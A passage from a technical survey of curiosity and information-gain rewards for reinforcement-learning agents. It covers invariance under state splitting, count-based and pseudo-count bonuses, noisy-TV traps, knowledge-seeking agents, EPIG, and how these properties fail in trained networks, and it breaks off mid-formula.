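In *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019) reach a similar result from behaviour. They study a person who gives up some utility to get information before choosing an action, and assume that an observer sees how often the person takes each action in each state. Two states are equivalent if every available action has the same payoff in both. *Invariance under compression* requires the person to choose each action with the same probability in equivalent states, and to keep those probabilities if all the probability of these states moves to one of them.

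Suppose someone wins a point for correctly naming the result of a fair coin toss, and can trade points for information about it, at one point per unit of expected reduction in uncertainty. The designer may list heads as one state or split it into two equally likely states, "heads on a wet day" and "heads on a dry day", and may do the same for tails. The table shows how often the best strategy gives the right answer.

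| States listed | Cost based on entropy (natural logarithms) | Cost based on $1-\sum_w p(w)^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, tails | 73% | 75% |
| Heads in two versions, tails | 73% | 83% |
| Heads and tails in two versions each | 73% | 100% |

With the quadratic cost, irrelevant detail about the weather lowers the cost of information about the coin, so the person acquires more of it. With the entropy cost, the person behaves the same way for every list.

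Caplin and colleagues prove that, among uniformly posterior-separable costs, only multiples of Shannon's measure satisfy invariance under compression. A uniformly posterior-separable cost is the expected rise in some convex function $T$ of beliefs. The proof first shows that $T$ must treat all states alike. The slope of $T$ as probability moves from state $j$ to state $i$ must then have the form $f(p_i)-f(p_j)$ for some function $f$.

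The next step uses two equivalent states. Because the person acts the same way in both, every posterior gives them the same relative weights as the prior does. If the prior shifts a little probability from one to the other, each posterior shifts in proportion to the weight $x$ that it gives them. The best strategy requires the slopes of $T$ at two chosen posteriors to differ by a fixed difference in payoffs, so both slopes must change by the same amount. This makes $x f'(x)$ equal at both posteriors, and varying the decision problem shows that it is a constant $\kappa$. Therefore

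$$f(x) = \kappa\ln x + \text{constant}, \qquad T(p) = \kappa\sum_w p(w)\ln p(w),$$

which is negative entropy apart from terms that don't affect the cost. The argument needs at least four states, and invariance under compression then extends the result to two and three.

Invariance under compression resembles Shannon's grouping axiom, but Caplin and colleagues consider the resemblance superficial. Grouping constrains the measure of uncertainty directly, while invariance under compression constrains only what people do. The theorem also assumes that the cost is uniformly posterior-separable, so it doesn't show that indifference to irrelevant detail alone implies a logarithm.

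People often don't behave as the Shannon model predicts. Caplin and colleagues cite experiments in which some states are harder to tell apart than others, whereas the model treats all pairs of states alike. A designer may have a similar reason to reject the model for an agent. Suppose a room's temperature is equally likely to be 20, 21, 39 or 40 degrees. One sensor reveals whether the temperature is above 30, and another reveals whether it is either 20 or 40. Both give 1 bit of information, but the first lowers the expected variance from 90.5 to 0.25, and the second doesn't lower it. Information gain ignores the distances between worlds, so it scores the two sensors equally, even though the first is more useful for setting the heating.

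### Splitting states in count bonuses

Count-based bonuses have a related problem, because the count depends on which situations the designer treats as the same state. If an agent visits one state $N$ times and earns $1/\sqrt n$ on the $n$-th visit, its total is about $2\sqrt N$. If the designer splits the state into $k$ parts and the agent visits them equally often, the total becomes

$$k\cdot 2\sqrt{N/k} = \sqrt k\cdot 2\sqrt N.$$

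If the nth visit to a state earns a bonus of 1/√n, a hundred visits to one state earn a total of 18.6. If that state is split into four and the visits are divided equally among them, the total is 34.6, and if every visit is described as a new state, it is 100. An agent that always goes where the next bonus is largest will keep the counts of all states roughly equal, so if one room counts as four states and an identical room as one, the agent will visit the first room about four times as often.

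This became a practical problem when researchers moved from small grids to images and games. According to *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (2022), three earlier methods failed without their count of visits within an episode. But if every state is unique, every count is 1 and the bonus no longer distinguishes new places from old ones. For a household robot, a clock or a tree moving outside the window can make each camera image unique. One of the three methods, NovelD, failed completely on MiniHack, a set of tasks based on a dungeon game, because each observation included a time counter.

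The remedy in that work, E3B, replaces the count with a measure of how unusual an observation's features are compared with those seen earlier in the episode:

$$b_t = \phi(o_t)^\top C_{t-1}^{-1}\,\phi(o_t).$$

Here $\phi(o_t)$ is a list of features of the observation, and $C_{t-1}$ summarises the features of earlier observations. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (2023) points out that if each state has its own feature, the bonus becomes count-based again. Otherwise, observations with similar features partly share a count, so the features determine which situations are treated as the same.

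E3B learns its features by training a network to work out which action the agent took between two observations. A clock doesn't help with this, so the training does little to make the network represent it. The same is true of the alarm in Viteri and colleagues' environment, which rings or stays silent whatever the agent does, but the alarm is what the agent should learn about. Features can also fail to separate situations that should count as different. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) observes that E3B and NovelD compute novelty from the current observation, even when the relevant state depends on the history. An agent that returns to a room after finding a key elsewhere may see exactly what it saw before, although it can now open the door.

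### An axiom for rewards based on visits

Nedergaard and Morales Araya (2026), in *An Information-Geometric Approach to Artificial Curiosity*, ask which visit-based rewards do not depend on how the designer represents the states. In their framework, the reward for a state depends only on a probability density at that state, and they set two conditions:

- The reward must stay the same when the agent's behaviour carries the density forward by one step. This forces the density to be the *occupancy*, the long-run share of time that the agent spends in each state.
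- Merging states must never lower the total reward, and must leave it unchanged exactly when the merger loses no information.

They prove that the reward must then be $f(1/p(s))$, where $p(s)$ is the occupancy density and $f$ is strictly concave. To see why concavity matters, let state $i$ have occupancy $P_i$ and volume $V_i$, so that its density is $P_i/V_i$. If the merged state has occupancy $P=\sum_i P_i$ and volume $V=\sum_i V_i$, then

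$$\sum_i P_i\,f\!\left(\frac{V_i}{P_i}\right) \le P\,f\!\left(\frac VP\right),$$

with equality only if all the merged states have the same density. This is Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of a concave function is at most its value at the average.

The volumes reconcile this result with the $\sqrt k$ calculation above. If the agent spends half its time in a state of volume 1 and the reward is $4(\sqrt{1/p}-1)$, a member of this family, each visit earns 1.66. If the state splits into four equally visited parts of volume 1/4, each part still has density 1/2, and the reward does not change. But an ordinary count gives every listed state a volume of 1, so each part has density 1/8 and the reward rises to 7.31. The invariance therefore holds only if the designer fixes the volumes in advance and divides them whenever a state splits. Choosing the volumes means deciding how much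 each part of the environment should count. Nedergaard and Morales Araya leave the choice of state representation to future research.

They narrow the family further by asking how the agent should balance the bonus against a task reward. As the weight $\beta$ of the bonus increases, the best occupancy should move from the one that earns most at the task to the uniform one along a *geodesic*, the equivalent of a straight line in a curved space. If the agent can achieve every occupancy, this leaves one family, apart from changes that do not affect the argument:

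$$I_\alpha(s) = \frac{4\,\big(p(s)^{-(1+\alpha)/2} - 1\big)}{(1-\alpha)(1+\alpha)}.$$

At $\alpha=0$ the reward is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ apart from a constant, where $n$ is the number of visits to the state, so it matches a count-based bonus. As $\alpha$ approaches $-1$ it becomes $-\ln p(s)$, which rewards the agent for visiting states as evenly as possible. $\alpha$ determines how strongly the agent avoids neglecting a state. Suppose only one of two states earns a task reward of 1 per step, and $\beta=0.1$. With $\alpha=0$, the agent spends 2.8% of its time in the other state, but with $\alpha=-1$ it spends only 0.005% there. Without a task reward, $\alpha$ makes no difference as long as the agent can visit all states equally often, because doing so maximizes every reward in the family.

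Nedergaard and Morales Araya call their second condition "information monotonicity". It compares two descriptions of the same behaviour, while evidence monotonicity compares two policies. They justify rewards based on occupancy by noting that more visits to a state give the agent more samples of whatever it is estimating there. This is reasonable if each state has its own unknown quantity, such as its average task reward, but less convincing if one visit answers the question permanently. In the small environment that Viteri and colleagues use to test visiting states evenly, the agent never reads the unknown bit.

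### Which unknowns count

Even if a designer chooses information gain, it must be information about something. Caron and colleagues study agents that seek information about $\theta$, the parameters of their model of the environment. For the next state $s'$, the expected gain is

$$H(s') - \mathbb{E}_\theta\,H(s' \mid \theta),$$

the uncertainty in the agent's forecast minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the parameters. If two parameter settings always give the same forecasts, listing both makes no difference. But every distinction that affects some observation counts, whether or not anyone needs it. A cleaning robot that reads a random 20-digit serial number gains 66 bits, while finding out whether the floor is wet gives it at most 1 bit.

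*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme example. A program has to learn an unknown curve, but the user needs its height only between 0 and 1. Heights at points a distance $r$ apart have correlation $e^{-r^2}$, and each measurement has as much noise as the prior has variance. Suppose the program measures the curve at 10, 20 and so on up to 100. The measurements are almost independent and give about half a bit each, or 5 bits in total. But the heights at 10 and 1 have correlation $e^{-81}$, so the program learns almost nothing about the heights between 0 and 1. With measurements at $M, 2M, \dots, M^2$, the information about the curve grows without limit as $M$ increases, while the information about the heights between 0 and 1 falls to zero.

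They propose to reward information about future predictions instead. Let $x_*$ be an input on which the user will want a prediction, drawn from a chosen target distribution, and let $y_*$ be its label. The value of learning the label $y$ of a candidate $x$ is the *expected predictive information gain*, or EPIG:

$$\text{EPIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x_*}\big[I(y;\,y_* \mid x, x_*)\big].$$

In a test with 100,000 candidates described by two numbers each, BALD did much worse than choosing at random because it tended to pick examples at the extremes. EPIG did not have this problem. In another test, the task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, but the candidates included all ten digits. EPIG did much better than BALD, even when the researchers drew the target inputs from the full set of candidates instead of only from 1s and 7s. On three other datasets, EPIG matched or beat BALD.

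Bickford Smith and colleagues credit David MacKay with a 1992 measure similar to EPIG, which averaged the information gained about predictions on a fixed set of inputs. *When, Where, How* (2026) applies EPIG to large pretrained models for tabular data. These models make new predictions from labelled examples without retraining, so the method can compare the target predictions under each possible label of a candidate. A candidate gets a low score if its label is already certain or is irrelevant to the targets.

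Because EPIG averages over separate predictions, it again rewards each question separately. If the two coins under the cups are the targets, EPIG gives no value to learning whether they differ. *Causal-EPIG* (2025), which adapts the method to estimating the effects of treatments, describes both averaging over targets, which ignores the dependence between them, and scoring all targets jointly, which captures it but requires much more computation. The right choice depends on how the answers will be used. Counting a question a thousand times is correct if a program will face it a thousand times and each wrong answer does harm, but it is double counting if someone needs the answer only once.

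The consistency properties do not determine the target. Undiscounted information gain about any question $Q$ whose answer depends on the world has sequential invariance and order invariance, doesn't change when worlds split into indistinguishable copies, and gives no reward for observations unrelated to the world. This holds whether $Q$ is the serial number or the state of the floor. Evidence monotonicity does favour the broadest target, because an agent rewarded only for information about $Q$ gets no extra reward for evidence about anything else. The broadest target suits a probe whose scientists have not yet chosen their questions, but it would lead a robot that only has to clean the floor to spend its time reading serial numbers.

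## Whether a reward for learning ignores noise

An agent may fail to predict something because it hasn't learned enough or because the thing is random. More observations can help in the first case, but they don't help predict the next toss of a fair coin. An agent rewarded for surprise or prediction error earns reward in both cases. Information gain distinguishes between them, but the distinction depends on what the designer chooses to count as part of the world.

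### Ignorance and chance

Let $O$ be the next observation and $W$ the actual world. Rearranging the formula for mutual information gives

$$H(O) = \sum_w q(w)\,H(O \mid w) + I(W;O).$$

$H(O)$ is the expected surprise, the average of $-\log_2 P(o)$. The sum over worlds is the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew which world was actual, so learning cannot remove it. $I(W;O)$ is the expected information gain. Squared prediction error splits in the same way. The variance of a numerical observation is the average of its variances within each world plus the variance of its mean across worlds.

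Suppose an agent can toss either of two coins. It knows that the first is fair, but the second's chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. On the first toss the agent gives heads a probability of 1/2 for either coin, so the expected surprise is 1 bit in both cases. All of it comes from chance if the coin is the fair one, while for the other coin 0.72 bits come from chance and 0.28 bits are information about the bias. The table shows the expected totals for 1,000 tosses of each coin.

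| Total over 1,000 tosses | Fair coin | Coin of unknown bias |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise (bits) | 1,000 | 725.7 |
| Chance (bits) | 1,000 | 721.3 |
| Information gain (bits) | 0 | 4.4 |
| Squared prediction error | 250 | 167.7 |

An agent that maximises surprise or squared error tosses the fair coin, which it has nothing to learn about, because the other coin usually becomes easier to predict as its bias emerges. In the alarm environment, the surprise reward also wrongly favours the running display over inspection. Surprise is a poor measure of learning even when the unknown coin stays hard to predict. If 50 of its first 100 tosses land heads, the next toss still brings 1 bit of surprise but only 0.007 bits of information.

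### The noisy television

The problem is as old as artificial curiosity. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces it to two papers that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991, one that used prediction error directly as a reward and another that proposed rewarding errors that shrink over time.

This remedy works for an ideal Bayesian agent with the two coins. The expected surprise of the fair coin stays at 1 bit, so there is no progress to reward. For the unknown coin, it falls from 1 bit towards an average of 0.72, so the expected total reward for progress never exceeds 0.28 bits. Information gain from the same coin has no such limit, because its total is the sum over all tosses of the extra surprise that comes from not knowing the bias. The total progress reward is only the amount by which that extra surprise has fallen.

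Rewarding improvement takes a lot of computation when the model is a large neural network, because the agent has to measure how much each new observation improves the model. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, give this as the reason such methods are hard to scale. Raw prediction error takes much less computation, and it stayed in use.

Prediction error can also work surprisingly well as a reward. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, without showing them the score or telling them when an episode ended. The reward was the error in predicting features of the next image. Agents that used features from a network trained to infer the agent's own actions outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, and agents that used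 features from a fixed random network did so in 70%. The researchers suggest this is because game designers are good at leading players from one new thing to the next. In Breakout, for example, every hit makes the pattern of bricks more complicated, while losing the last life brings back a familiar screen.

The same study tested an environment where an agent can keep being surprised without making progress, a three-dimensional maze containing a television whose channel the agent could change. With either kind of feature, the television slowed learning drastically, though some agents still learned the maze eventually. The experiment is good evidence that the television can trap agents, but because each curve averages only three runs, it is weak evidence about how often they escape.

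Features trained to infer the agent's actions can filter out a clock or a television that changes by itself. But when the agent holds the remote control, a new picture is a sign that it has just pressed the button, so the features have to represent the screen.

In their paper on random network distillation, Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too little data, randomness in the environment, a model that is too limited or lacks necessary information, and training that fails to find the best available model. Only the lack of data is a reason to explore. The entropy split has two terms because it assumes exact Bayesian updating over a list of possible worlds that includes the actual one. Trained agents can also make errors because their models are limited or their training is imperfect. For instance, a pseudo-random number generator follows a fixed rule, but a network that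 never finds the rule will keep making errors, and an agent rewarded for those errors can keep watching the generator.

"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" uses a bonus equal to the error in predicting the output of a fixed random network applied to the current observation. The same observation always produces the same output, so the target is no longer random, but the observations can still be random. For example, a screen of 200 random black or white pixels has $2^{200}$ possible pictures, so an agent will practically never see the same one twice.

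*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) uses such a screen in a test that is easier to interpret than the maze. Half of a 30×30 grid is predictable, and each visit to a cell in the other half produces 200 new random pixels. The best forecast for each random pixel is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so the distance between forecast and picture stays at $\sqrt{200}\times 0.5 = 7.07$ however long the agent trains. Accuracy on the 450 predictable cells measures what the agent has learned. The paper also tests random network distillation twice, once on the pixels and once on the cell's position, to separate the effect of new pictures from that of new places.

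### Agents that only want to know

While engineers worked on games, theorists studied ideal agents with no task at all. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proposed a Bayesian agent whose only goal is to explore its world, so that no teacher has to define rewards for it. There are three main versions, which differ only in the reward for an observation $o$:

- Square: $-P(o)$
- Shannon: $-\log_2 P(o)$
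- Kullback-Leibler: $H(q) - H(p_o)$

The Square and Shannon agents look for observations they consider improbable. This is a sensible way to learn in a deterministic environment, where every $H(O \mid w)$ is zero and expected surprise therefore equals expected information gain. In such environments, the value of both agents' behaviour is guaranteed to approach the best possible, as measured by their own reward. The guarantee doesn't cover random environments, where the chance term is not zero.

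Even without a noise source, an entropy-seeking agent can be misled if it ignores the probability that no observation arrives. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, describe two equally likely worlds that may end before producing an observation. Action α produces a 0 in one world and a 1 in the other, each with probability 0.1. Action β produces a 0 with probability 0.5 in both, so it can't tell them apart. An agent that makes this error values α at $2\times0.05\times\log_2 20 = 0.43$ and β at $0.5\times\log_2 2 = 0.5$, so it chooses β and learns nothing. Rescaling the probabilities of the observations to sum to 1 corrects the ranking, giving 1 bit for α and 0 for β.

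The Kullback-Leibler agent avoids noise for a reason that a change of formula makes plain. Bayes' rule gives $p(w \mid o)/q(w) = P(o \mid w)/P(o)$, so the expected information gain is also

$$\sum_w q(w)\,D\big(P(\cdot \mid w)\,\|\,P\big),$$

the average divergence between each world's forecast and the agent's own. If every world gives the same probabilities for the pictures on a television, these forecasts all agree with the agent's, and every term is zero. The agent earns a reward only where the worlds it considers possible disagree.

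Orseau and colleagues proved in 2013 that this agent does not treat noise as information, for any countable set of random environments. They also proved that it avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps and learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take. Leike and Hutter point out that an ordinary Bayesian agent can lack this last ability, since it learns the value of its own policy but not necessarily what other policies would have yielded.

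These theorems describe an ideal agent that no computer can exactly implement when the worlds include every computable environment. Leike and Hutter show that, for a finite horizon, a program can approximate a nearly optimal policy by revising its answer until it settles, but there is no general way to tell when it has settled.

Aslanides (2016) tested simplified versions of all three agents on a 10×10 grid in *AIXIJS*. The agents planned six steps ahead by sampling possible futures. In one test, a square next to the starting point produced random observations from a very large set. With 1,000 equally likely pictures, for example, each observation gives about 10 bits of surprise, while checking whether an ordinary square contains some object gives at most 1. The Square and Shannon agents stayed at the noise source and stopped exploring. The Kullback-Leibler agent ignored it and explored normally.

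Aslanides designed that square as a trap, but a milder source of noise also hindered the agents. In another test, the grid contained a dispenser that gave a reward with probability 0.75 whenever the agent stood on it. The table shows the percentage of reachable squares that each agent had visited after 200 steps, as a mean and standard deviation over 50 runs. One model assumed a single dispenser at an unknown location in a known maze, while the other treated the contents of each square as a separate unknown.

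| Agent | Only the dispenser's location unknown | Every square unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler | 77.2 ± 20.6 | 98.8 ± 0.9 |
| Square | 66.2 ± 27.4 | 86.9 ± 7.8 |
| Shannon | 65.9 ± 29.6 | 72.7 ± 10.0 |

When only the location was unknown, the Square and Shannon agents found the dispenser and stayed, because its output still gave them 0.81 bits of surprise per step. The Kullback-Leibler agent had nothing left to learn and moved at random. This took it to more squares, so its 11-point lead is partly accidental. The larger gap in the other column is better evidence, because there the agent still had a reason to visit new squares. Aslanides attributes some of the Shannon agent's poor result to its planner, which does not work well with rewards that have no upper limit.

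The only source of noise in this grid was also the only source of task reward, so an agent drawn to noise also earned reward. The Square and Shannon agents collected more task reward than a Bayesian agent designed to maximise it, and Aslanides could not explain why. An agent drawn to noise can therefore appear to explore well if it is scored in only one environment.

### When the unknown keeps changing

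Whether information gain ignores noise depends on which possible worlds the agent is trying to tell apart. Suppose an agent throws a die that it knows to be fair. If it is only trying to learn the die's bias, a throw gives it no information. But if it is tracking the current state of its surroundings, including which face is up, each throw creates a new unknown, which the agent resolves by looking at the die. Belikov points out in a research agenda from September 2026 that such an agent earns $\ln 6 = 1.79$ nats (2.58 bits) for every throw and can keep doing so forever, a problem Belikov calls "camping on a toy".

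This does not violate noise indifference as defined earlier, because looking at the die reveals something about the unknown. However, the same die can be described in two ways. In the first, there is a single world in which each face has probability 1/6. In the second, each world fixes the results of all future throws in advance, and all lists of results of a given length are equally likely. Both descriptions give the same forecasts and the same surprise. The surprise is all chance in the first description but all information in the second, because every world there is deterministic and the chance term is zero.

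Nobody can tell from an agent's forecasts alone which description is right, because that depends on what the agent needs to know. A delivery robot needs to know whether the traffic light is red now, even though the answer will soon be out of date, so treating the light as noise would be a mistake. The current face of a die has the same mathematical form, but knowing it is usually worthless.

One possible repair is to subtract reward when uncertainty rises. The throw then subtracts 2.58 bits and the look adds them back, so the agent gains nothing by continuing. This is the potential-based reward from earlier, applied to the current state of the surroundings. But the agent also loses reward when a traffic light changes out of its sight, which gives it a reason to prefer places where little happens.

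Belikov doubts that any change to the agent can solve the problem, and proposes changing the environment instead. Every action would use energy, and an agent low on energy would move weakly and erratically until it found food. The agent would have to leave the die from time to time, but it could return after eating, and each throw would still give as much reward as before. Belikov presents the idea as an experiment to run, with tests that include a noisy television and a controllable toy.

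### How much there is to learn

A coin with a fixed but unknown bias poses a milder problem. The agent does learn about the bias, and each toss brings less information than the one before. But the total grows without limit, like the logarithm of the number of tosses, because the bias can have infinitely many digits.

| Tosses | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total expected information gain (bits) | 1.23 | 2.74 | 4.38 | 6.04 |

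Ten times as many tosses of one coin add only about 1.66 bits, so almost anything else soon becomes more attractive. But tossing 1,000 different coins ten times each earns 1,232 bits, about 200 times as much as tossing one coin 10,000 times.

Discounting keeps the total finite in many such cases, but not all. Sun and colleagues imagine an endless row of gambling machines. The $n$-th machine has $n$ possible results with unknown probabilities, and for large $n$ the first pull gives roughly $\ln n$ nats. The number of available machines grows so fast that the best available gain at step $t$ rises like $e^{t^2}$, which is about 55 nats at the second step and 8,100 at the third. A fixed discount factor $\gamma$ multiplies the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, which shrinks too slowly to offset this growth, so the discounted total is infinite for every $\gamma$ above zero. If the available gain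 only doubled at each step, a discount factor below 1/2 would keep the total finite.

The discounted total is finite if the agent has a fixed, finite number of states and actions and learns the transition probabilities from a standard type of prior. Sun and colleagues also show that, for any policy, looking only $\tau$ steps ahead leaves out at most $g\gamma^\tau/(1-\gamma)$, where $g$ is the largest expected gain that any single action currently offers. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\tau = 50$ and $g = 0.28$ bits, this is at most about 0.014 bits.

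Without discounting, the expected total reward can't exceed the entropy of the prior. If the coin's chance of heads is one of eleven equally likely values, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, the agent can expect no more than $\log_2 11 = 3.46$ bits however often it tosses. Any finite list of worlds has such a limit, but a countably infinite list may not, since the entropy is infinite if the $n$-th world has a probability proportional to $1/(n(\log n)^2)$, counting from $n = 2$. The designer can avoid this by choosing a prior with finite entropy, as *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) does for an agent that considers how much information it would gain from a mentor's guidance. For the die, listing all future throws as part of the world makes the prior entropy infinite, which is why the rewards never stop.

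A finite limit on expected information gain also restricts how long exploration can interfere with a task. BayesExp, an agent that Leike and Hutter describe, explores for a while whenever it could gain more than a threshold amount of information, and otherwise pursues its task. If the prior entropy is 10 bits, the expected number of steps that each offer an expected gain of at least 0.1 bits is at most 100, because otherwise their gains would add up to more than 10 bits. This bound is an average over the prior, so in a world with a prior probability of 1/1,000, the expected number of such steps could be as high as 100,000.

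### Is trivia an inconsistency?

A surprise reward that keeps an agent watching a fair coin violates noise indifference. An information-gain reward that leads an agent to measure the biases of a thousand coins does not, because the agent earns every bit by learning something. Those biases are unimportant, like the serial numbers the robot reads, but none of the consistency properties requires a reward to ignore unimportant facts. The fault lies in what the designer asked the agent to learn. The same is true of the die if the designer has listed its current face among the unknowns.

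An infinite total causes an inconsistency, though for a different reason. An agent that tosses one coin of unknown bias forever has an infinite expected total, and so does one that alternates between two such coins. Tossing both gives strictly better evidence but earns no more reward, which violates evidence monotonicity. A prior with finite entropy removes the infinite totals, but it doesn't make the agent prefer important questions.

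To ignore irrelevant information, the reward has to depend on a purpose. *Exploration Potential* (2016) proposes a quantity that resembles information gain but takes the task's rewards into account. It measures how uncertain the agent still is about the value of the policies that might be optimal. The paper proves that an agent learns to act optimally in the long run if and only if this quantity falls to zero. If the biases of some coins don't affect the task's rewards, the agent can leave them unmeasured. Without a task, the designer can reward only information about a chosen set of questions, so that coin tosses irrelevant to those questions earn nothing.

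## Whether the properties survive in learned models

Most of the guarantees so far depend on one fact about Bayesian agents: before they look, their expected new belief equals their old one. Trained networks need not behave this way. Let $\bar p$ be the average of the new beliefs a learner reaches across the observations it might get. Without the assumption that $\bar p = q$, its expected information gain is

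$$\mathbb{E}\,D(p_o\,\|\,q) = \big[H(q)-\mathbb{E}\,H(p_o)\big] + \sum_w \big(\bar p(w)-q(w)\big)\log_2\frac{1}{q(w)}.$$

The last sum is zero for a Bayesian agent, but for any other learner it can add reward that doesn't come from a reduction in uncertainty. For example, if an update lowers a belief from 0.9 to 0.85 on average, the extra reward is 0.16 bits.

### A learner that forgets

Suppose an agent reads a hidden bit, its belief in the right value rises from 0.5 to 1, and it earns a reward of 1 bit. Later training on other data overwrites what the network learned, and the belief returns to 0.5, so the agent earns another bit when it reads the same hidden bit again. If the designer rewards the agent only after observations, the agent isn't penalized for forgetting, and it earns 100 bits over a hundred cycles from a hidden bit whose entropy is 1 bit.

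A Bayesian agent can't collect reward by repeatedly forgetting and rereading the same bit, because once its belief is 1, its expected next belief is also 1. Discounting reduces this problem but does not remove it. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and two steps per cycle, the forgetful agent's return is $1/(1-0.81) = 5.26$ bits, so it prefers rereading one bit forever to learning four new bits at once and keeping them.

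Rewarding the divergence for every change of belief, including forgetting, makes the problem worse. Moving from 0.5 to 0.99 earns 0.92 bits, and forgetting, which returns the belief to 0.5, earns another 2.33. Rewarding the realised fall in entropy works better, because forgetting then loses exactly as much reward as relearning gains. However, the designer has to measure the belief before and after every training update, not just after observations.

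An information-gain reward can reward an agent for false confidence. Suppose a network receives one report from a witness who is right 90% of the time, and trains on it repeatedly as if each copy came from a new witness. The probability it assigns to the report being true rises from 0.5 to 0.9, then to 0.988, and eventually to nearly 1. Its entropy falls by nearly 1 bit, although the report justifies a fall of only 0.53 bits.

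### Estimates of information gain

VIME, which Rein Houthooft and colleagues introduced in 2016, approximates the true posterior over a neural network's weights with a simple distribution called the *variational posterior*. After each step, the agent's reward is the divergence between the new and old variational posteriors. Caron and colleagues point out that the agent can compute this reward only after seeing the next state, which makes it awkward to use for planning.

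The simple distribution often treats unknowns as independent, so the reward can fail to match the evidence. This happens with the two fair coins under cups if the dealer reveals that they differ. The usual variational method finds the independent beliefs that diverge least from the true posterior, and these beliefs must give no probability to combinations the dealer has ruled out. Independent beliefs can only do that by becoming certain of one combination, such as heads on the left and tails on the right. The agent then receives a 2-bit reward for a 1-bit answer, and its belief is wrong half the time. Distributions over network weights are smoother, so the errors are usually milder, but sequential invariance no longer has a proof.

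*Ensemble disagreement* trains several networks on the same data and rewards the agent where their predictions differ. Caron and colleagues compute it with their formula for expected information gain, treating each network as a possible world. The result is exact if the networks are the only possible worlds and are equally likely. With five networks, the reward for one observation is at most $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits.

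The correspondence fails over many steps. Bayes' rule would shift probability towards the networks that predicted well, and the total reward could never exceed 2.32 bits. In practice, the designer weights the networks equally and retrains them, so new disagreements can appear and produce more reward. The ensemble also gives no reward for an observation that would correct a mistake all five networks share, because their predictions agree.

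Random network distillation does not estimate a posterior. It rewards random pictures, and the total reward depends on the training schedule. If the network trains once every hundred steps, an agent can collect the same bonus many times before the prediction error falls.

Pseudo-counts have a closer connection to information gain, which Marc Bellemare and colleagues established in 2016. Let $\rho$ be a model's forecast probability for an observation $x$, and $\rho'$ its forecast for $x$ after seeing $x$ once more. The pseudo-count $\hat N$ is the number of past sightings, out of a total $\hat n$, that would explain the change:

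$$\rho=\frac{\hat N}{\hat n},\qquad \rho'=\frac{\hat N+1}{\hat n+1},\qquad \hat N=\frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}.$$

For a Bayesian model that mixes a fixed set of worlds, Jensen's inequality gives

$$D(p_x\,\|\,q)=\sum_w p(w\mid x)\ln\frac{P(x\mid w)}{\rho}\;\le\;\ln\frac{\rho'}{\rho}\;\le\;\frac{1}{\hat N}.$$

The middle step uses the fact that $\rho'$ is the average of $P(x\mid w)$ under the new belief. As an example, take a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the first toss lands heads, the three quantities are 0.19, 0.29 and 1 nats. After 98 tosses, half of them heads, the information gain from the next toss is about 0.005 nats. At that point $1/\hat N$ is 0.02, but the commonly used bonus, $1/\sqrt{\hat N}$, is 0.14.

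The proof gives an upper limit on the information gain, not an estimate. That information is about how often observations occur, not how the environment responds to actions, so the proof doesn't conflict with the pseudo-count agent's failure in the alarm environment. If training a network on $x$ lowers the probability it assigns to $x$, the pseudo-count is negative.

### When the bonus fades

The proof by Caron and colleagues that the information-gain bonus fades to zero assumes that the posterior concentrates on the true model. This requires a prior that does not rule out the true model and data that can distinguish it from other models. The forgetful learner violates this assumption because its belief never settles, and its bonus never fades.

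They also give a rate for Gaussian processes, a standard Bayesian model of unknown functions. If the environment's response has $k$ inputs and smoothness $\alpha$, the bonus shrinks like $n^{-1/(2+k/\alpha)}$ after $n$ observations. With four inputs and $\alpha=2$, halving the bonus takes 16 times as much data. A simulated ant in their experiments has 35 inputs, counting position features and joint controls. With that many inputs and the same $\alpha$, halving the bonus takes about 740,000 times as much data, so it can persist for an entire training run even if it fades in theory.

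Their experiments used ensembles, which the theorem doesn't cover. In one, they gave Mountain Car noise that was stronger at high speeds and near the bottom of the valley. Under random actions, ensemble disagreement fell towards zero, while prediction error and forecast entropy levelled off well above it. They then trained agents that planned with the learned model, using either disagreement or forecast entropy as the bonus. Within 1,000 steps, the disagreement agent reached the goal in 18 of 20 runs and the entropy agent in 8. With equal noise everywhere, the figures were 17 and 10.

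Uneven noise thus accounts for only a small part of the entropy agent's disadvantage. Planning mattered at least as much, because agents that received the same bonuses but did not plan earned no more than a random agent in the equal-noise version. On a simple chain of 50 states, Gaussian processes did only slightly better than ensembles, which suggests that the approximation does little harm to performance in easy environments.

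Sukhija and colleagues also use an ensemble, but reward an upper bound on the information gain. For each output $j$ of the model, let $\sigma_j^2$ be the variance of the ensemble's predictions and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise. The bonus is

$$I_u=\sum_j\log\Big(1+\frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sigma^2}\Big).$$

Apart from a factor of one half, this bound equals the information gain if the outputs are independent and the beliefs about them are Gaussian. With other beliefs, it can rank tests wrongly. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1. One test has two equally likely results, $-1000$ and $1000$, and another has eight, spaced 10 apart. The first test gives 1 bit of information and the second gives almost exactly 3. Even with the factor of one half, the bound is 10.0 bits for the first test and 4.5 bits for the second, so an agent that maximises it runs the less informative test.

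Their algorithm, MaxInfoRL, chooses actions with probabilities proportional to

$$\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha + I(s,a)\big),$$

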